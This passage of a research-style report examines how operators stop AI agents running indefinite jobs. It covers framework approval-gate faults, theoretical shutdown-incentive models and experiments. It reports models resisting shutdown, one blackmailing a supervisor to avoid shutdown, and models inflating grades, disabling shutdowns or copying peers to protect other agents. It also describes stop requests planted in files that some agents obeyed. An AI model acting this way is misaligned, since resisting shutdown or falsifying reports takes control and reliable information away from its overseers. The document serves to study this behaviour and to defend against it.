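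Khan mapped this fault more precisely by generating 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions behind the gate. The gate therefore holds back the actions that depend on it, and a maintainer could fairly reply that a risky action should have its own gate. Khan answers that LangGraph's manual describes pausing the whole workflow, and that he found no warning in the documentation that neighbouring actions continue. He leaves the maintainers to say whether each gap is a bug or a design choice.

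### How often do agents run into these gaps?

To test whether real models would trigger the approval failure, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran every task 100 times per model. The failure can occur when a model requests the consequential action and a lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. DeepSeek V4-flash always requested the consequential action in a turn of its own.

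He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, 300 runs for each model. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

Khan's live runs confirm that a real model can trigger the fault in a real framework. The workflow placed the consequential action beside the approval gate, so an action escaped every time a model made the two requests together. The figure of 215 therefore reflects only how often these models combine requests on tasks chosen for that purpose.

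The same combination did not appear on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems that other researchers wrote. The models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none of these also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan therefore calls the everyday gap latent, because the framework would let the action through but the models rarely combine the two kinds of request.

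That protection comes from how the models usually behave, and a different task can remove it. In nine of its 52 sets, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together. Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs that each had two separate consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. In τ-bench's reference answers, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks also need at least two consequential changes. No one has measured how often this happens in companies' live systems.

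### Reports from users

Users have reported related failures. Khan searched the public issue trackers of all six frameworks and found 13 reports that directly described a failed control. Six concerned work that started again after a pause, five concerned several approval requests pending at once, and two concerned cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph workflow kept running after the program cancelled it. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out, as in Khan's own test. Other users asked how to stop a running agent, or reported that a cancellation did not reach the deepest agent in a chain.

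Some reports describe the opposite problem: stopping or pausing an agent destroys work the user wanted to keep. Users complained that cancelled runs lost any progress the framework had not yet saved. In another report, a program dropped an agent's other tool requests when one of them needed approval. If a developer prevents work from continuing after a stop by killing everything at once, users will lose more of the work they wanted to keep.

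The reports show that these problems occur outside a laboratory, but not how often. Most come from LangGraph, which has the largest issue tracker, and nobody knows how many users had the same problems without reporting them. None of the 13 reports describes an action taking effect while a person was still deciding whether to allow it, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own experiments. He suggests that operators may not notice it or may blame the tool, which is plausible but untested.

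### A gate outside the framework

Khan built a repair called SoundGate, a separate program that every consequential action has to pass through. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it sends SoundGate a request. The request identifies the run and the action, and states whether a person has to approve it. SoundGate then checks the request in a fixed order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
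2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action and the tool proceeds.

SoundGate detects duplicates by their labels, so a repeated request must have the same label as the first. A refund, for example, might be labelled with its order number. If the software creates a new label each time, SoundGate cannot recognise the repeat. If two different refunds share a label, SoundGate rejects the second, which is inconvenient but safer than paying twice.

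When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. To check that SoundGate did not obstruct legitimate work, he also ran 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval. It released all 20 changes that the agent requested, with a typical delay of about a millisecond per change. Twenty episodes are too few to show that an agent completes as many tasks with the gate as without it, and Khan presents them only as a first signal.

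Khan checked a mathematical model of SoundGate with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. It went through about 75 million states and found no violation. A separate proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions. The proofs cover only the model, so Khan tested the real program by giving it and the model the same random sequences, 12 million operations in total. Their answers never differed. The work also exposed two errors in earlier versions, one of which could release the same action twice.

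All of this holds only for actions that go through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool acts without permission. Khan's strongest remedy is to have the operating system block the tool's other connections, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unnoticed. He built and tested this only on Linux. SoundGate also has to be running, because the tools do not act when they cannot reach it.

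SoundGate controls which of an agent's actions take effect. It cannot recall an action it has already released, and it does not end a worker thread that survives cancellation. If job C, the endless memory loop, sent its changes through SoundGate and the operator cancelled its run, SoundGate would block every later change, but the loop could keep reading notes and using the processor until someone killed its process.

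## Why might an unending task give an AI system a reason to keep running?

The faults in today's stop controls are ordinary software faults, which would occur whatever the model was disposed to do. Theorists have spent longer on the worry that an agent pursuing an objective can usually achieve more of it while running, so it has a reason to keep running. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An indefinite job, unlike fetching coffee, never finishes, so that reason would not go away.

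In this literature, an agent "prefers" an action or has a "reason" for it when its objective ranks that action above the alternatives. The argument does not require the agent to have feelings about being switched off.

### What continuing is worth

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one step ahead counts as 0.99 and a reward two steps ahead as 0.99². An operator is about to stop it permanently. The agent can prevent this, perhaps by editing the shutdown script, but doing so reduces its reward by 5.

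Suppose an agent values each step of a job at 1, discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, and loses 5 if it resists a shutdown. If the job has three steps left, continuing is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², or about 2.97. That is less than the 5 it would lose by resisting, so the agent allows the shutdown. If the job never ends, continuing is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so resisting leaves the agent 95 better off.

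| Situation | Value of continuing | Worth paying 5 to prevent the stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps left | 2.97 | No |
| Five steps left | 4.90 | No |
| Six steps left | 5.85 | Yes |
| 100 steps left | 63.40 | Yes |
| Indefinite job | 100 | Yes |
| Indefinite job, discount of 0.8 | 5 | Break-even |
| Indefinite job, discount of 0.999 | 1,000 | Yes |

A finite job can also give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown if it is long enough. But the value of the remaining work shrinks as the system makes progress, and eventually becomes too small to justify resisting. If the job is indefinite, remaining work that is worth 100 today will still be worth 100 after a year.

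An agent's incentive to keep running depends as much on how it discounts future benefits as on the length of the job. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under certain conditions, agents patient enough to be useful will give something up now to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed later, and that more patient agents will give up more. A discount factor of 0.8 per step removes the incentive in this example, but the agent would then count a benefit 20 steps away at about 1% of its value. That would make it bad at maintenance, where much of the benefit comes later.

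The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises its discounted reward, and nothing except the cost of 5 counts against interfering with the stop.
- Resistance always works. If it works only sometimes, it still pays on the indefinite job whenever the chance of success is above 5%.
- The stop is permanent. If the operator is only restarting the machine and the indefinite job resumes five steps later, the agent loses 4.90, which is not worth a cost of 5.
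- Reward arrives at every step. If a finite job instead pays 100 on completion, an agent with three steps left has about 98 at stake. Job B, the database migration that is 90 seconds from its commit, could provide a strong incentive for this reason.
- The objective covers the whole job. Job C, the memory loop, reaches a safe point every 30 seconds, and an agent whose objective covered only the current pass would have little to lose by stopping.

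The main theoretical proposals each try to break the link between continuing and reward.

### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, and interruptions can distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows this in a world with two places. In the first, the agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step indefinitely. It can also move to the second and get 1 per step, but an operator may interrupt it there, which gives it no reward and sends it back to the first.

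With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts the agent, but at most 1.75 if interruptions come at least half the time. Staying is worth 1.8. An agent that treats interruptions as part of its task therefore stays where nobody can interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, and keep the override from affecting what the agent learns. Some learning methods do this already. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each situation, and they differ in one term:

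- Q-learning adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the *best* action available next.
- Sarsa adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the action the agent *actually takes* next.

When an operator forces the agent to do something unrewarding, Q-learning still bases its estimate on the best available action, so the interruption does not lower the estimated value of the step that led to it. Sarsa bases its estimate on the forced action, so the agent learns to avoid situations where interruptions happen. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's estimate with one drawn from the agent's own policy fixes this. In the running example, the agent would then value continuing at 100 whether or not an operator might step in, and giving up 5 to prevent the stop would reduce that to 95.

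The guarantee requires the agent to try every action often enough to learn its value, so early in training the stop button must sometimes do nothing. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that a press fails is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. That failure rate would be unacceptable to an operator who needs to be able to halt the system at any time.

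The result also does not cover every learning method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models with reinforcement learning.

Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. Yudkowsky disagrees, because the result does not cover an agent that foresees a stop. He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent would have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. The disagreement depends on where the stop appears. In the theorem, the stop is an override within the agent, which then carries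 on. A coding agent, however, can read the script that will kill its process and account for that event in its plans.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

Another approach is to make shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against humanity. The system would have a reason to seize the detonator unless it were indifferent to the explosion.

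A fixed reward for shutting down does not achieve this. In the running example, if the reward is below 95, the agent still gives up 5 to continue the indefinite job. If causing a shutdown also requires giving up 5, any reward above 105 gives the agent a reason to cause one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves both results in general. A reward of 100 would work for the indefinite job, but an agent with three steps left in a finite job would gain by having itself shut down.

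They therefore examine a correction that changes with the agent's prospects. The agent follows its normal objective, U_N, while nobody has pressed the button, and a shutdown objective, U_S, once somebody has. After a press it also receives a bonus that depends on its earlier action, *a*:

bonus(*a*) = expected U_N if nobody presses, given *a* − expected U_S if somebody presses, given *a*

For the indefinite job, the bonus is 100 − 0 = 100. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100 and resisting is worth 95, so the agent does not resist. With three steps left, the bonus falls to 2.97, and the agent still does not resist.

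The bonus is a serious problem for background work because the agent has no reason to make the things it starts stoppable. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent will not give up anything, however small, to make the machinery halt on command, because the bonus cancels whatever it would lose under the shutdown objective. If an agent built this way launched the nightly library update (job D), it would have no reason to make any effort to pass a stop order to the sub-agent.

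The agent can also gain by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It can also build a device that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, and the bonus after a press is set to the same 10. The agent builds the device because it now gets 10 either way. An agent monitoring a company's systems might similarly arrange to be shut down whenever its results looked bad.

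*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, which calculates the agent's prospects as if someone outside had set the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating sub-agents that will not stop, but still no reason to tell the operator what they need to know.

### Treating the stop as information

An agent may also accept being stopped because it is unsure whether its work is useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to benefit a person but does not know exactly what she values. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

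Suppose an agent believes an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the user to decide, a rational user will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational user, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

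The agent has no incentive to wait for a person's decision if it is certain and the person makes mistakes. If the agent is sure the action is worth 10 and expects her to stop it wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. Acting without waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong will act without waiting for the same reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is inefficient.

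An indefinite job could gradually weaken an AI system's incentive to defer to its operator, which shrinks as the system becomes more certain of what the operator wants. A monitor that has run for a year with its operator's approval has a lot of evidence that its work is wanted. "The Off-Switch Game" models only one round, so this goes beyond what it proves, but the same reasoning suggests that systems running the longest jobs may have the least reason to defer.

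*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a 2025 paper, describes a case in which the shutdown command works as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank any amount of another. If obeying a stop command outranked the task in this way, it would not matter whether continuing was worth 100 or 1,000.

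### Preferences that ignore length

Thornley proposes changing what the agent can compare. His theorems suggest that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to a long run that earns $1. If it is exactly indifferent between the $1 run and some short run, the extra dollar makes it prefer the $2 run to the short one, which gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown.

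This follows only if a small improvement to one option always turns a lack of preference into a preference. Thornley would train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, however good either run is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the rule that an agent has a preference between two histories only if they have the same length. Thornley adds that if one option does at least as well as the other at every possible length and better at some, the agent should choose it.

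An indefinite job is a hard test for Thornley's proposal, because only shutdown determines how long the job lasts. Suppose that if the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 90% chance that it is stopped after three steps and a 10% chance that it is never stopped. Resisting reverses those odds but lowers the agent's score by 5. An ordinary maximiser resists, because its average score is about 85.3 if it resists and 12.7 if it leaves the button alone. Thornley's agent instead compares the two options at each run length. Leaving the button alone scores 2.97 against −2.03 if the run lasts three steps, and 100 against 95 if it never ends. Leaving the button alone is better at both lengths, so the proposal passes the test.

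The system passes because resisting shutdown has a downside. If an action speeds up the work however long the system runs, and also makes the system harder to stop, the same rule favours taking it. Giving the harness broader permissions could do both.

Designers also have to define the length of a run carefully. A monitoring agent, for example, needs a reason to clear disk space now so that it does not crash next week. If a crash counts as ending the run, just as a shutdown does, the agent has no reason to spend effort preventing one. Measuring length up to an authorised stop avoids this problem, because the time after a crash still counts as part of the run, and the agent receives no reward for it.

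The experimental evidence comes from gridworlds, which are simple simulations made of squares. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents that could extend a game by moving onto certain squares. The training reward fell when an agent kept choosing the same game length. The agents learned to pursue their goals almost optimally at each length but chose between lengths nearly at random. Random choice is good evidence of neutrality in a game, but an operator who wants monitoring to continue until further notice would not want the agent to end it at random.

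### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal and putting obstacles between the system and that goal. They imagine keeping the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offering the system access in exchange for useful work. If the system learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the goal works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

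The standard objection to building agents that gain from shutdown is that they might manipulate people. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent, if it cannot reach the button, might do deliberate harm so that people press it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that successful manipulation only leads to the system shutting down, after which its developers can start again. This describes the end state fairly but leaves out any damage the agent does to persuade people. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using such systems mainly to test the development process, and later deploying systems with other goals. The deployed systems would then not keep shutting down at work, but they would also lack the tripwire that a goal of shutting down provides.

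This proposal suits indefinite jobs poorly. If shutdown is the reward for completing a task, a system whose task never ends never receives it, unless its designers divide the task into fixed terms. Conitzer considers another arrangement, in which shutdown is the primary goal and the system does useful work when it cannot reach that goal. The work then does not need an end. But he warns that a system previously trained to complete every objective might postpone shutdown until it had done the secondary task as well as possible, which would mean postponing it indefinitely if that task had no end.

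### Plans that can be aborted

Most of these proposals focus on whether an agent accepts a stop, and less on the state in which it leaves its work. Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry on a website of AI safety explanations, includes this second concern among its "harder versions" of the problem. The system should safely abort any plans in progress, and design its plans so that it can.

Soares and colleagues show why shutdown is hard to specify. If an agent is constructing a building when it is told to shut down, halting all the machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started could keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. Orseau and Armstrong leave a related case open. If an operator interrupts an agent every night at 2am, the agent should arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm. They say this may need "a completely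 different solution". Their safely interruptible agent learns to act as though no further interruption will come, so it has no reason to prepare for one.

Carey and Everitt come closest to a formal version of the requirement. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: whenever the person requests shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse.
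- *Caution*: the expected result of shutting the agent down is no worse than a neutral level, which they set at zero.

They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the person no worse off, on average, than that neutral level. Caution is needed because an agent could meet the other two conditions and still make itself indispensable, so that a well-informed person never wants to stop it. A monitoring agent might become indispensable without any plan to resist shutdown, if a company dismissed the staff who used to watch its systems. The agent would obey a stop order, but the company could not give one without leaving those systems unmonitored.

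For the agent with four jobs, caution applies when it starts the work. Abandoning the test run or the memory loop would do little harm, but abandoning the migration during its last 90 seconds would do a lot. A cautious agent would therefore make sure the database could undo a partial change before starting the migration, or start it only when a stop was unlikely. However, the condition for caution allows some harmful shutdowns because it covers only the total result. An agent that had already done 50 units of good could make its own shutdown do 40 units of harm and still meet the condition.

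Vigilance is hard to achieve for background tasks because people often put work in the background so that they can stop watching it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition requires constant supervision. They also discuss agents that shut down when they should without being told to, but such an agent has to know what its operator values.

### Do these arguments apply to language models?

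The mathematics describes agents that maximise something, and language models probably do not. Developers use rewards in training, but a deployed model usually receives none while it works, and it has no built-in discount factor of 0.99. As Conitzer points out, a goal stated in a prompt is only one influence on a model's output, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions. The value of 100 for an indefinite job therefore does not predict what a coding agent will do when someone presses stop.

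Turner and colleagues argue mathematically that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of the values they assign to outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper, makes the broader objection that this reveals little about how an agent will behave with the values it actually has. Developers choose a model's training, so its values are not a random draw from all the possible ones. The paper also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

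These objections weaken the claim that resistance is the default, but a particular system could still resist shutdown. Thornley's theorems apply to any agent that acts as if it had preferences meeting certain conditions, even if it does not maximise reward or have desires in the ordinary sense. A language model might act this way on some tasks and not on others.

An indefinite job could also lead a model to delay stopping even if the model doesn't calculate reward. A model that has learned to finish what it starts may treat unfinished work as a reason to continue. That reason goes away when a build or a test run is complete, but it persists under an instruction to keep the notes tidy, because that work is never complete. Experiments are needed to determine whether models behave this way.

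## Do AI models let themselves be stopped when work is unfinished?

Researchers test this by giving a model a task and then announcing a shutdown, or asking it to stop, before it has finished. Most recent models comply nearly every time if they can check that the request is genuine. Some older models resisted in most trials, and some recent ones ignore many requests they cannot check. Nearly all the tasks were short and finite, so the results are only indirect evidence about jobs that run indefinitely.

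### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a notice that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway.

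*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had not told them to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but it fell much less for Grok 4.

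| Instruction about shutdown | Trials in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The first and last figures for Grok 4 come from a press account, News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. But the last figure matches the highest rate Schlatter and colleagues report for any model.

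The last row is the most surprising, because the models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user prompt holds the request of the person using the model. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority, so moving the instruction to the system prompt should have made the models more obedient. The result matters for agents with background work because developers would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

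Schlatter and his colleagues had published their first results through Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in July 2025. In that round, o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 trials when given no instruction about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time once they were instructed to allow shutdown. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 never resisted, with or without the instruction. Since Grok 3 never resisted and Grok 4 usually did, an operator cannot assume that a new model will allow shutdown because the previous one did.

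### Do unclear instructions explain the resistance?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the models faced conflicting instructions. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but they weren't told which instruction took priority.

The DeepMind researchers rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority and to explain that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that this eliminated resistance in all three models they tested. Resistance also stayed at zero when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have made a wish to survive most visible.

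In a control experiment, the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This suggests that these models stopped readily once nothing was left to do, but a background agent with an indefinite job never reaches that point.

Later trials support the DeepMind explanation only in part. Clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance, and the strongest wording reduced even Grok 4's resistance to 2%. But Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, an instruction that clearly gives shutdown priority. In the 2025 experiments, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 47% of trials under a similar instruction. The effect of placing the instruction in the system prompt is also hard to explain by ambiguity, since the same words from a higher authority should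 make the priority clearer.

The DeepMind instructions named the action that counted as compliance, which may explain part of the difference. A model told only to "allow" a shutdown might not know whether to request the next problem, wait, or submit what it has. This ambiguity would be easy to fix in a product, but it would not explain the trials that Schlatter and his colleagues counted, in which models actively prevented the shutdown.

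The two groups disagree less about motive than their exchange suggests. Schlatter and his colleagues blame incomplete tasks, as they say in their title, and the DeepMind researchers mainly argued against a survival drive. The evidence for such a drive is weak. When Palisade Research added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model tested. But Palisade's researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

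The models' own explanations are not reliable evidence of what caused the behaviour. Many models acknowledged that they had prevented the shutdown and wrote that they had to finish the task, but others reported following their instructions when they had done the opposite.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that a model may resist shutdown for reasons other than an unfinished task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic later found that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail without an explicit goal. Because the scenario gave the model an obvious means of pressure, it is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would resist an ordinary stop.

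*Revisiting the shutdown problem* urges caution about the maths experiment too, because it was a single task in which no one stood to be harmed, and because the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models once they had clear instructions. These are good reasons against inferring a future catastrophe from the trials, which is the inference the paper examines. But an operator needs to know whether the model they are running will stop, and an average over thirteen models does not show that.

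The DeepMind explanation is not entirely reassuring for indefinite jobs either. If models resist shutdown because nobody has told them which instruction takes priority, developers have to specify this in advance for every such job.

### Stop requests during ordinary software work

Other models have since replaced most of those in the maths experiment. *ShutdownMod* tests newer ones on more ordinary work. It takes a recording of an agent's work, cuts it off at a random point, adds a request to stop and has a model respond. The recordings come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a set of real sessions between developers and coding agents.

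The model can stop, postpone the stop or refuse it. It can also first have the harness check a digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Seven models each received 9,000 requests, in six wordings that ranged from a plain request to stop now to a warning that the task had used 95% of its budget.

Across all three sets, the seven models together did not follow 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers had earlier run a smaller version without the signature check, with 300 requests per model on each of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The table includes the Terminal-Bench results from that version. Its last column covers a different test, in which the researchers planted 32 stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore these, because anyone who can edit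 a file could have put one there.

| Model | Not followed, SWE-bench | Not followed, Terminal-Bench | Not followed, SWE-chat | Not followed, Terminal-Bench without signature check | Planted requests that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
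| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench but obeyed only one planted request. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed nearly all the genuine requests but also stopped for most of the planted ones. Neither result is good for an operator. The signature matters because a model that cannot tell who is asking can avoid one of these errors by making more of the other.

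The signature check came with other changes, including a named trusted operator and a reminder in each request that the check was available, so the comparison does not show which change made the models more compliant. A valid signature also does not guarantee that a model will stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine.

Grok 4.6 failed to follow at most 0.4% of signed requests, but this does not show that xAI has fixed the problem seen in Grok 4, because the two experiments measure different things. In the maths task, a model could interfere with the shutdown mechanism itself. In *ShutdownMod*, the model only replies to a request, and the researchers block any command it proposes. A model that would interfere with a shutdown script if it had the chance could still get a perfect score. The test also does not show whether a model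 would try to keep the operator from sending the request.

### Why the newer models carried on

The researchers had another model label the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. Three of the categories bear on unfinished work.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
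| The request is a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

These are shares of the failures, not of all requests. In many of the other failures on Terminal-Bench, the agent expressed doubts about whether the request was genuine, and in about half of those on SWE-bench it gave no reason. The labels describe what the agent wrote, which may not be what caused its behaviour.

Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When instructed to stop immediately in the budget warning, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

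Postponing a shutdown is not obviously bad behaviour, since a developer might well prefer to wait a few seconds for a finished fix. But *ShutdownMod* counts every postponement as a failure. An agent that asked for 90 seconds to commit the database migration (job B) would score the same as one that ignored the request and kept working indefinitely. On SWE-chat, 70.5% of the failures were explicit postponements or refusals. In 18.5% of the failures, the agent agreed to stop without asking for a delay but still chose the "defer" action, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

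On the two benchmarks, most failures were agents that simply issued another command. A harness that watched only for explicit refusals would miss them.

The researchers also tested whether agents were less willing to stop near the end of a task. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% at the start of the recordings to 1.2% at the end, and agents claimed more often to be nearly finished. This is consistent with an agent that cares about completing the job, because the last steps would matter most to it. An agent that valued each remaining step equally would have less reason to resist as fewer steps remained. On Terminal-Bench, however, the rate peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Position in the recordings was also measured by the number of messages rather than the amount of work left, so the SWE-bench pattern is only suggestive.

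The models may have behaved better than usual because they recognised a test. To gauge this, the researchers had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. With the stop request included, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98 on average. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave a reference set of real deployment transcripts. The low failure rates on SWE-chat are therefore harder to attribute to test recognition, although the tested models may have judged the transcripts differently.

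### Stopping another agent

An agent that manages sub-agents may have to stop them, or at least pass on an order to stop. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that models do not always do this faithfully.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Yujin Potter and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one setup, the model graded another agent's work, which deserved a low score, knowing that such a score would lead to that agent's shutdown. The model also had access to a record of how well the two agents had cooperated.

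The prompt did not mention protecting the other agent, according to Dawn Song, who led the research (Fortune, 2026), but all eight models did so in some runs. Some inflated the score, and in other setups models disabled the shutdown or copied the other agent to a different server. Rates reached 99% in the most extreme case, which shows how strong the effect can be but not how common it is. They were generally higher when the other agent had been cooperative.

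When an independent team repeated some of the tests with a human employee who would lose their job, four models bent the rules for the human about as often as for an AI agent, so this behavior need not be loyalty among AI systems. A model may have learned from human writing not to get a helpful colleague fired, but the operator gets a false report whatever the reason.

Models can also resist their own shutdown more often when another agent is present. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models on decisions about their own shutdown, with and without information about a peer. Adding the peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Not every model reacted this way, and some complied fully. But an agent that runs sub-agents always has peers, so tests on a single agent could underestimate how often it will resist.

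*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published in September 2026, describes the largest of these experiments. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models in groups of agents. Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. Interference was more common with more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Forbidding interference made it less common but did not eliminate it.

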